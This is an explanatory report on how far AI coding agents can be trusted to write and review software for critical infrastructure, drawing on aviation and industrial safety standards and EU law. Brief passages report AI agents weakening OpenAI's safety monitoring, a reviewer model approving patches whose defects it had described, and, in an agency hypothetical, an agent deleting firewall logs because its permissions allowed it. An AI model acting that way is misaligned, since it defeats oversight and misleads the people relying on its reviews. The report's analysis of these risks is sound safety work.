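Suppose that 2 changes in every 100 have a serious defect, and that each of two reviewing agents misses 30% of such defects. If their misses are independent, 9% of the defects get past both (0.3 × 0.3), or 0.18 per 100 changes. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second agent adds nothing, and 0.6 per 100 changes get through. A company that merges 1,000 changes a day would ship about two serious defects a day in the first case and six in the second.

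Real agents' errors are partly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the two reviewing agents' errors had the same correlation, they would miss the same 13.4% of defects (0.09 + 0.21 × 0.3 × 0.7), and about 0.27 defects per 100 changes would get through. That is about 50% more than if their misses were independent, but less than half of what one agent alone would let through.

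Each added agent helps less than the one before. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, which matches the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21). By that formula, a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones. A team that has five agents vote on every finding therefore shouldn't treat a unanimous vote as five independent opinions.

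These judges were not reviewing a power company's code, and the correlation depends on which models a team chooses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve. This is unfortunate because people will probably check the best models least.

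Better models also make fewer mistakes, and this can matter more. If each agent missed only 10% of the defects, 0.2 defects per 100 changes would get through even if both missed the same ones. That is almost as few as two independent agents would let through if each missed 30%. An operator choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider how many defects it misses as well as how much it differs from the first.

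In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from combining two models. The study is small, and Song could not confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

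paddo, a programmer who has other companies' models review changes after Claude, found a serious bug in 29 of 51 such reviews. One bug let a user read another user's files, much like the flaw in the customer-records page. The figure is a rough one, as paddo says, because a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new and not ones Claude had missed. It also lacks a comparison, since a second review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

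### Forty-eight versions of one program

Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

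Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents. They ran 48 agent-written versions, in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification that different agents had misread.

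Voting still helped. Single versions averaged 387 failures, and groups of three averaged 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no observed failures. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single version, so voting was little use in those groups. An operator couldn't have told which kind of group it had without an answer key like the one the researchers used.

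These results give some support to Monperrus's proposal to replace human reviewers with independent agents, but they also show why agreement among agents is weak evidence that code is correct when the problem is in the specification. If the billing specification didn't mention rollovers, several agents could write or approve the same wrong rule. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, an AI reviewer checked a program that calculated interpolated rates by the wrong method. In all five attempts, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the program correct.

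A reviewing agent can also identify a defect and approve the change anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, and 16 of those reviews described the defect. A rule like Anthropic's, under which an unresolved finding blocks the merge regardless of the agent's verdict, would have stopped at least some of those patches. It would also delay some acceptable changes, but of 27 rejections of patches that counted as correct, 24 described a real defect, usually one that the official repair also had.

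All these calculations assume that the reviewers are trying to find defects. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is one reason some people think agents should not review other agents' work.

### Would it work for a power grid?

None of these teams ran infrastructure as critical as a power grid. OpenAI's product was an internal test version used by hundreds of its staff and some outside testers. Claude Code matters more because many programmers give it access to their machines, and a bad update could reach many of those machines at once. That is presumably why the updater still needs a person's approval.

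StrongDM comes closest to critical infrastructure, because its software controls access to customers' servers and a flaw could let an attacker into all of them. It advertises that Fortune 100 companies trust its products, but McCarthy doesn't say which of the products customers use came from the factory, so their trust isn't evidence that the factory's code is safe.

Public accounts of failures give little detail. Lopopolo writes that OpenAI's product sometimes breaks and that the team fixes it, but doesn't say how many incidents there have been. Luhui Dev's *Claude Code Incident Review* discusses three faults in Claude Code that got past testing and reached users, and that Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing. That record is ordinary for a popular program, and it doesn't show that more human reading would have caught the faults. Nobody has reported a disaster at any of the three companies,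 but all three chose what to publish, and two of them sell coding agents.

The projects are also young. Five months is barely longer than the time Microsoft's July update ran before it failed. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years, and warns that the results may not apply to teams that haven't built a similar harness.

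It is also less clear who would be responsible for a failure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* observes that at StrongDM no person reviewed the code, wrote the test it passed, or built the imitation service it ran against, while the law is based on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. A customer could presumably still hold the company to its contract. After a blackout, though, investigators would want an engineer to explain why the software opened a breaker, and the engineer might have to ask an agent. Anthropic keeps a named person responsible with the rule "You land it, you own it", which gives that person a good reason to check the result but no extra time to do so.

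The biggest difference is how much harm a mistake can do. Lopopolo's policy makes sense because a correction takes minutes and a few hundred colleagues can put up with a fault in the meantime. A power company can use the same policy for its internal reports or its public outage map, but not for the relays that disconnect a damaged line, where a wrong command can injure a repair crew before anyone can reverse it.

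A grid is also harder to simulate than Slack. StrongDM's agents can check their simulation of Slack by sending a message to the real service and comparing the results. Grid operators have good simulators, but they can't black out a city to check how well those simulators predict a rare combination of failures. Agents that built both the control software and the simulator could put the same misunderstanding into both, in which case every scenario would still pass.

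An operator can adopt most of these methods and still have people read code. OpenAI's structural rules could make the reading more manageable. A power company could require every breaker command to pass through one small module, and have its linters block any code that bypasses it. If agents wrote 30,000 lines a day and 600 of them were in that module, two people reading 150 lines an hour each could review all 600 in two hours. The billing fix shows the risk of sorting changes purely by folder, because unread code elsewhere could still send the module a wrong command. So the module needs its own checks, such as one that prevents any other program from switching on a power line while a crew is working on it.

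## Aviation and industrial safety standards

A power company that let agents write its breaker module would still have to convince outsiders that the module was safe. Aircraft makers have for decades had to satisfy a regulator such as the FAA that an airliner's software is safe before the plane can carry passengers. The regulator doesn't accept the programmers' assurances alone, however good the programmers are.

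Most makers do this by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe completed in late 2011. DO-178C requires evidence about the code itself, much of it from someone other than the code's author, so it doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote the code. Like agents, human programmers make mistakes they can't explain and solve the same problem differently on different days, so a process that copes with human programmers might cope with agents too.

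An AI model that runs inside an aircraft, such as a neural network that recognizes runways in camera images, is much harder to approve than software written by an AI agent. The agent's finished work is ordinary code, which people can read, test and leave unchanged for years, and the aircraft flies without the agent. A neural network's behavior comes from its training, so engineers can't trace an output to a line that somebody wrote to meet a requirement.

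### Levels, requirements and tests

Engineers assign each piece of software a level from A to E based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The level determines how many results, called objectives, the maker has to demonstrate. One objective is that the code does what the detailed requirements say.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence | Code that tests must cover |
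|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The level is assigned to the software rather than to each change, so any change to Level A software, even one as small as the billing fix, has to meet the Level A objectives for everything it affects.

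Engineers break the system's requirements down into software requirements, then break those down further until a programmer can write code directly from them. They record which requirement each part of the code implements and which tests check it. If the electricity company had done this, its rule for adding 100,000 would have been linked to a requirement about meters that pass 99,999, and that requirement would have been linked to a test that the agent's new rule would have failed. These links also record why the code exists, knowledge that Storey found teams using AI tend to lose.

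None of this helps if the requirement is missing or wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing their noses down. The software worked as specified, but the specification let it act on readings from a single sensor.

After the tests pass, engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, they can fill any gaps with further tests based on the requirements. If no requirement explains a piece of code, they have to add the missing requirement, remove the code or justify keeping it. An agent can easily write tests that run every line, as Willison found, but it may take the expected results from the code it is testing. Under DO-178C the expected results come from the requirements, so errors in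 the code don't carry over into them.

LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, explains that Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For example, an airliner's spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing, should rise if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. If the programmer writes "and" instead of "or", the spoilers need all three conditions. A test with all three true and a test with all three false would both pass despite the error, and together they run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision.

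MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests here. In one, the pilot has armed the spoilers and the gear is carrying weight, but the wheels are not spinning, perhaps because they are sliding on a wet runway. The spoilers should rise but don't, which exposes the mistake. Critics have long complained that MC/DC is extremely expensive and that studies have not shown it to be worth the cost.

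### Who may do the checking

For 30 of its 71 Level A objectives, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to verify an item. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing company Rapita Systems, notes that the standard does not define independence any further. A close colleague can therefore qualify, even if both programmers learned the same misconception from their manager.

It is unclear whether a second agent would count as an independent check, since even different models tend to share errors. If an agent's verdict replaced a required human check, the maker would also have to show that the agent was a reliable tool. The safest reading for now is that an agent can help with an independent check, but a person other than the author has to perform it.

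IEC 61508 is a more general standard, covering electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical reactor or stop a turbine. Several industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for cars. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and, unlike DO-178C, attaches a failure rate to each. For a system that works continuously, SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Each lower level allows ten times as many, up to one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1. These rates apply to the complete safety function, including sensors, valves and software.

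IEC 61508 also recommends development methods for each level and requires assessors to be more independent as the level rises. An independent person can assess a SIL 1 system, but an independent organization must assess a SIL 4 system. A company that has one of its agents assess another's work would not meet the SIL 4 requirement, however different the agents' models are.

### When a tool needs to be qualified

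Programmers also rely on tools, and a faulty tool can put the same mistake into every program it is used on. If a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, DO-178C and its companion DO-330 require a maker to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its job.

Some aircraft makers draw control rules as diagrams and use a code generator to turn them into C. Engineers then have to check that the C matches the diagrams, but they can skip much of that work if the generator is qualified. To qualify a generator for Level A software, its developers must work about as rigorously as the developers of the software itself. A tool that only looks for mistakes usually needs less evidence, because it can miss an error but can't add one to the software.

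An agent would be very hard to qualify as a code generator. It can write different code for the same request, so engineers can infer little about one output from testing another. Qualification also applies only to a particular version, and the developer may replace the model every few months.

The developers of a conventional generator can list the kinds of diagram it accepts, state what code each should produce, and test them all. The main problem with an agent is that it accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and nobody can write down the right code for every request. An operator could freeze one version of the model and remove the randomness from its answers, but the agent might still write correct code for one wording of a request and faulty code for another.

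The alternative is to check everything the agent writes. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, said that AI tools may not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the output. Otherwise, users who rely on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The document is a discussion paper, not a rule, and doesn't mention coding agents. But the same reasoning would let an agent write flight software, provided that people produced all the usual evidence.

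### What this does to the savings

The more of a project's budget goes to verification, the less a coding agent can save by writing the code. According to the lecture slides *Dependability and Security Assurance*, verification and validation normally take more than half of a system's development budget, and critical systems cost more to validate than others. Suppose a project costs $100 million, with $25 million for requirements and design, $15 million for writing code and $60 million for verification. An agent that wrote all the code at no cost would save 15%. If reviewing the code cost $5 million more because reviewers could not ask its author what it meant, the saving would fall to 10%.

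Agents could save more by drafting tests, linking them to requirements and looking for gaps. If this cut the verification bill by a quarter, the project would save another $15 million. But somebody has to check this work too unless the agent is qualified for it. An unqualified agent is well suited to finding missing tests, because an engineer can confirm a gap in a minute, but not to deciding that none are missing, which an engineer can confirm only by redoing the work.

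### Three billion hours

An alternative to these practices would be to test the finished software for long enough. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a program fails at random, at an average rate of exactly one failure per billion hours, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−T/10⁹).

To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once per billion hours on average, engineers have to run it without a failure for so long that a program that fails at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−T/10⁹) equal to 0.05 gives T = 10⁹ × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. If the program fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Repairing the fault produces a new program, so strictly the test has to start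 again.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated an even longer average wait for the first failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights implied a wait of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still leave a wait of 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that dependability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art.

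Fixing bugs until few remain doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose chance of failing on any given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first bugs. If the trend had continued, reaching the aviation target would have meant removing 23 bugs. The last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it by testing would take about 340,000 years. An agent might find it sooner by reading the code, but that wouldn't show how many other bugs remained.

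### Could a data center do the testing?

Cloud computing makes 3 billion hours of running time easier to reach than it was in 1993. A million simulated copies of a flight computer could together accumulate that much in about four months.

But the calculation is valid only if the test inputs occur as often as they will in service and somebody can recognize every wrong answer. If a simulator leaves out a rare combination of ice, sensor faults and crew actions, running more copies will not test it. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator's designers would have to know about almost every dangerous situation that rare, and engineers who knew about those situations could write them into the requirements.

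Time in service avoids the problem of an unrealistic simulator and can support the lower levels of IEC 61508. A maker with 10,000 identical controllers in the field collects 240,000 hours a day. If none of them fails, it has enough evidence for SIL 2 at 95% confidence after 12.5 days and for SIL 4 after about 3.4 years. The maker must also record every failure, and future conditions must resemble past ones. After Microsoft's July update, conditions stayed similar for more than three months, until maintenance coincided with the extra Teams traffic.

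The software also has to stay the same, which matters a great deal if agents are writing it. If the maker released a new version every week, each version would accumulate only 1.68 million hours, enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2. A small change wouldn't invalidate all the earlier evidence, but the maker would have to argue from the software's design that the change couldn't affect the safety function.

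Software that receives few inputs is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so its test can't be shortened this way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Ashmore accepts that measuring reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case.

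According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability that high. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

### Why review is necessary but not enough

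Nobody can run software long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours, so most of the confidence has to come from the design. Sometimes engineers can change the design so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. Suppose a program may wrongly try to energize a power line once in 10,000 hours, and a separate mechanical lock fails to stop it once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the line becomes live by mistake only once in a billion hours. Engineers can test the program's part of this claim in 30,000 hours, or 12.5 days on 100 machines.

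This is much harder with several versions of the same software. Butler and Finelli showed that a system of three versions, each failing once in a million runs, could in theory fail only about once in 100 million hours if the versions ran once a second, the majority won, and their failures were independent. If their errors instead had the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found between AI judges, any two versions would fail together about once in 5 million runs rather than once in a trillion. The system would then fail at least a fifth as often as one version alone, so the other two would add very little.

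Review is necessary because it can catch mistakes that tests are unlikely to trigger. For example, someone who reads the rule for energizing a power line can see that it never checks whether a crew is working on the line, even if a test would have to run for centuries to expose the mistake. Reviewers can also question a requirement, while a test based on that requirement only checks whether the software meets it.

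Review, like testing, can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours. By planting bugs, a company can estimate how well a reviewer finds bugs of that kind, but not how many others remain or how often each will cause a failure. If two reviewers find nothing, the code may be free of bugs, or both reviewers may have missed the same ones.

Butler and Finelli extended this point to development methods. To show by experiment that a method reliably produces software this good, researchers would have to use it on many programs and test each for more than 100,000 years. So nobody has demonstrated that careful people following DO-178C produce software that fails only once in a billion hours. Regulators accept the standard because it is a reasonable way to find mistakes and airliners have a good record with it.

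An operator can't reasonably demand experimental proof that agent-written code meets a failure rate that nobody has proved for human-written code. But the good safety record was achieved with a process in which people wrote and understood the code, and agents may make kinds of mistakes that the process was not designed to catch. An operator can reduce this risk by starting with software at lower criticality levels, where an unexpected mistake would do less harm.

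### What regulators and manufacturers have allowed

Most official work on AI in aviation concerns models used in operation. EASA's first formal proposal, in November 2025, covers systems that learn from data, and EASA will extend it to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper on more advanced automation, including operations with no person present. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report, examines how to verify AI for tasks such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. None of these documents permits or bans the use of agents to write flight software.

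Regulators and standards bodies have begun to treat AI tools separately. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work from the new rules. In industry, the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) by ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems.

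Companies in the industry disagree about what they can already do. A representative of Speedgoat, which supplies testing equipment, told Aerospace Testing International that "AI-generated code is not certifiable today", although the company supports AI-assisted testing. This is right in the sense that a maker can't rely on the agent instead of checking the code, but at least by EASA's reasoning about tools, enough independent checking could make the code certifiable.

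Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes a software engineer using Code Assistant, an AI application that produces software in seconds. Boeing doesn't say whether any of that software is for certified aircraft systems. In November 2026, AdaCore, which sells programming tools for critical systems, announced a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof, a mathematical check that the code meets its specification (*AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*).

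The most detailed trial is from the car industry. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that AWS and the car-parts maker AUMOVIO built for automotive software. AUMOVIO's engineers already link each function to its requirements, so the assistant could give the model the relevant ones, such as a rule that engine speed must stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. These requirements supply some of the knowledge that agents lacked in the security tests. Nine developers used the assistant on active production projects for two weeks.

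AUMOVIO let the developers generate and edit code with the assistant, but Zinovyeva and colleagues say that qualified engineers must review everything it produces. They also gave developers a separate command for checking any code against the company's rules, so that the agent would not decide when its own work needed checking. Developers also used it on code written by people.

In a separate test on 822 functions, AUMOVIO's production C code broke an average of 2.45 coding rules per function, compared with 1.22 for code generated by the best model. But the automatic checker recognized only simple patterns. Experienced programmers often leave out a check that another part of the program has already made, and the checker counted this as a violation. The models added checks everywhere and scored well. In C++, where more of the rules concerned the company's own conventions, the human-written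 code broke the fewest rules.

Zinovyeva and colleagues point out that those extra checks take up memory and make it harder to calculate how long the code will take to run, which matters in a braking system. Under DO-178C, they would also add verification work, because a check that can never fail leaves code that no ordinary test can reach, and an engineer has to justify or remove that code.

Of the nine developers, one said that the code always followed the rules, five said that it did most of the time, and one said that it never did. The trial was small, the developers volunteered, and nobody recorded how much generated code they kept or how heavily they edited it first. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether the generated code compiled or met its requirements. The trial therefore shows that a manufacturer will let engineers use an agent on safety-critical projects, but not that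 any of the agent's code passed certification or reached a car.

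## Official guidance and European product law

A water company, unlike an aircraft maker, usually doesn't need a regulator's approval before it installs new software. Governments have published a lot of advice on using AI in critical infrastructure, but operators don't have to follow it. Two European Union laws are binding, mainly on the companies that make software, and their requirements are the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

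### Advice on AI near physical equipment

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts a company's computers into levels, with sensors at the bottom and the business network at the top. Small predictive models typically work at the lower levels, where they might detect unusual behavior in a pump, while language models typically work at the top, on data exported from the equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

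The agencies also recommend pushing data out of the OT network, so that an AI system never has a standing connection into it. A person should be involved whenever AI actively controls equipment, and staff should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity. Kiro apparently lacked one when it used an engineer's permissions at Amazon. Like Bainbridge, they warn that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need when it fails.

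Most of this guidance concerns AI that runs alongside the equipment. It offers little on who should read the code if an agent writes a pump program on an office computer and never connects to the pump. It does cover AI that changes control logic in a working plant, where the agencies want safety limits and points at which a person has to step in, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it.

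### Advice on agents and vibe coding

Guidance specifically on agents followed on May 1, 2026, when CISA (2026) announced a document by six agencies from five countries. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also describe how to approve high-stakes actions, which need the agreement of several agents and a person. An operator that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for this procedure, so the agencies presumably expect some operators to go further than they recommend. They acknowledge that the use of agents in critical infrastructure is already growing.

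In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an agent installs security patches and can write to almost any file. An employee with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the record of any attack is deleted. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs at all.

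ASD's ACSC and its partners also want people, not the agent, to decide in advance which actions need approval, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which determines how many people must approve a change to Claude Code, fits this advice only if people set its rules and check its ratings.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more hopeful about AI-written code. In March 2026 it called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organizations at present but saw "glimpses of a new paradigm", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*. It is interested partly because human-written software isn't getting safer. According to NCSC research cited in ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, defects per line have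 stayed about the same while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. If both trends continued for ten years, systems would contain about seven times as many defects (2^(120/42) ≈ 7.2).

Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists six safeguards proposed by the NCSC's Dave Chismon, none of which requires a person to read every change. They include AI review of all code, whoever wrote it, and fixed rules that limit what a program can do even if an attacker takes it over. For example, a rule that lets a water company's website connect only to its own database would protect the pumps even if nobody had read the website's code.

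Officials use "vibe coding" more loosely than programmers such as Willison do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) describes a process in which the user reviews the AI's output and decides whether to approve it. An official warning about vibe coding may therefore also cover code that someone has reviewed.

None of these documents creates a legal duty, and CISA states that following its operational technology guidance is voluntary. An organization can still impose similar rules on its own staff. Defra, the British environment department, requires AI-written code to pass an automated scan before anyone merges it.

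### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, manufacturers must build in security from the planning stage and deal with vulnerabilities after the sale, and some products with an important role in security may need an outside assessment. Products that meet the rules carry the CE mark. The main duties begin on December 11, 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, updated in September 2026, still gives December 2027 for the full rules.

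The manufacturer is the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The act makes no exception for code that an agent wrote, so a company can't defend itself to a regulator by blaming the model. The act requires regular security tests and reviews, but it doesn't specify that a person must read the code. In principle, a team like StrongDM's could comply without reading any code if it could show that its other checks make the product secure.

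One duty already in force requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. It took effect on September 11, 2026. Under the deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker of pump controllers that learns of such an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, and that the duty continues after the maker stops supporting the product.

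Three days is a short time to work out how an attack succeeds in code that nobody at the company has read. An agent can do much of the analysis, but somebody still has to judge whether its explanation is right before the company sends it to the authorities. This is easier if the company's engineers have stayed familiar with the code.

The act is more lenient toward open-source projects. A steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that supports open-source software over the long term without selling it as a product. It needs a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't face fines. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a steward has to report attacks only to the extent that it is involved in developing the product. The dates are less clear for stewards than for manufacturers. According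 to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, manufacturers have been reporting since September, and stewards will report "once applicable". Stewards' duties presumably start with the main rules in December 2027.

A company that sells a controller with the Linux kernel built in is responsible for the security of the whole product, including any AI-written code in the kernel. It must also tell the kernel's maintainers about vulnerabilities it finds in their code and share any fix it has written, which could save them some time.

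The act leaves a large gap for critical infrastructure because it covers only products supplied to others. It doesn't cover a billing program that an electricity company has an agent write for its own use. Another EU law, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to manage the security of software they develop, but in much more general terms.

### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

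A manufacturer can be liable under the directive without having been careless. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A signed code review, however careful, is no defense if the product was defective.

Software is hard for outsiders to examine, so the directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant win.

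Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defense. Better agents could make it harder to use. If a widely available agent could have found the defect in an hour, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive covers companies that make a product for their own use. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A family whose home floods when faulty pump software bursts a water main could claim. Most of the losses from an outage like Microsoft's would fall outside the directive, including a day's sales lost by a shop because its email is down. Contracts may cover some of those losses, but they usually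 limit what the software supplier has to pay.

### Matching review to possible harm

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends risk-tiered review for AI-written code, with more review, testing and approval for changes that could do more harm. It considers an internal prototype without sensitive data less risky than code that handles passwords or supports critical infrastructure. The safety standards for aircraft software also match the amount of checking to the risk, but they set detailed requirements for each level.

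Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, offers a version called SHIELD. The letters stand for separation of duties, human in the loop, input and output validation, security-focused helper models, least agency, and defensive technical controls. Under SHIELD, agents stay out of production, a person reviews code that affects critical functions, other models and scanners look for flaws, and each agent gets only the powers its task needs. The list is sensible and mostly familiar, though Palo Alto Networks sells products for several of these jobs. Each company must still do the difficult part, which is deciding which functions are critical.

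A water utility might sort three kinds of change like this:

| Change | Worst plausible result | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours on a public web page | Some customers make a wasted trip | Automated tests and an agent's review, with people reading a sample |
| Leak-detection report | A leak runs for weeks, or a crew digs in the wrong place | The same, plus tests on past leaks and one reviewer who knows the pipe network |
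| Pump settings | Burst mains, contaminated water or injured staff | The same, plus a control engineer's approval, a simulation, and a supervised trial at one station |

The utility may use the same web page to list its opening hours and to tell people to boil their water. An error that hides a boil-water notice could make thousands of people ill, so the code that displays notices belongs in a higher tier than the code that displays the opening hours.

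The leak report shows why the reviewer needs to know the network. Suppose 3,000 homes use an average of 40 cubic meters of water an hour over the day, but only 6 an hour in the middle of the night. A leak of 4 cubic meters an hour raises the daily average by 10%, which could also be caused by hot weather, but it raises the night flow by 67%. If an agent wrote the report to compare daily averages, the report would run without errors and miss the leak. A leakage engineer would ask at once about the night flow. The report can't move a valve, though, if it uses data pushed out of the OT network, and a crew can check for a leak before digging.

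The smallest of the three changes could be the most dangerous. Suppose a pump on a 5-kilometer water main takes 60 seconds to slow to a stop, and an agent trying to save electricity cuts this to five. Pressure waves travel through the water at about 1,000 meters per second, so a wave takes ten seconds to reach the far end and return. If water flowing at one meter per second stops in less time than that, the pressure can swing by about 10 bar (1,000 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 1 m/s = 1 million pascals). A steady 60-second stop limits the swing to about a sixth of that. Ten bar is more than the normal pressure in most mains and could burst an old pipe.

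A reviewer who sees only that 60 has become 5 may well approve the change, so the utility should also program the pump's controller to reject any stopping time under, say, 30 seconds. Chismon proposes this kind of fixed rule, which works even when the reviewer is tired. An engineer has to calculate the limit for each main, and the agent must not be able to change it.

The utility should therefore base its tiers on what the code can affect, not on the size of the change, and revise them when it connects systems. If someone later lets the leak report close valves automatically, the report moves into the top tier even though its code has not changed.

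### Do these rules lead to real review?

Critics of such rules expect companies to sign off on code without reviewing it more carefully. The evidence from GitHub suggests that reviewers with too much to read approve more and comment less, and a legal duty doesn't give them more time. It can even leave less time for review, because they must also document their work or have an agent produce the "vibe compliance" that Kemper warned about.

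Defenders of liability reply that it gives companies a reason to care about results as well as paperwork. Suppose a thorough review of a pump-control change costs the manufacturer €800. One change in 5,000 has a defect that would cause €10 million of damage, and thorough review catches half of these defects. Each review then prevents €1,000 of damage on average, so a manufacturer liable for all the damage would save money by reviewing thoroughly.

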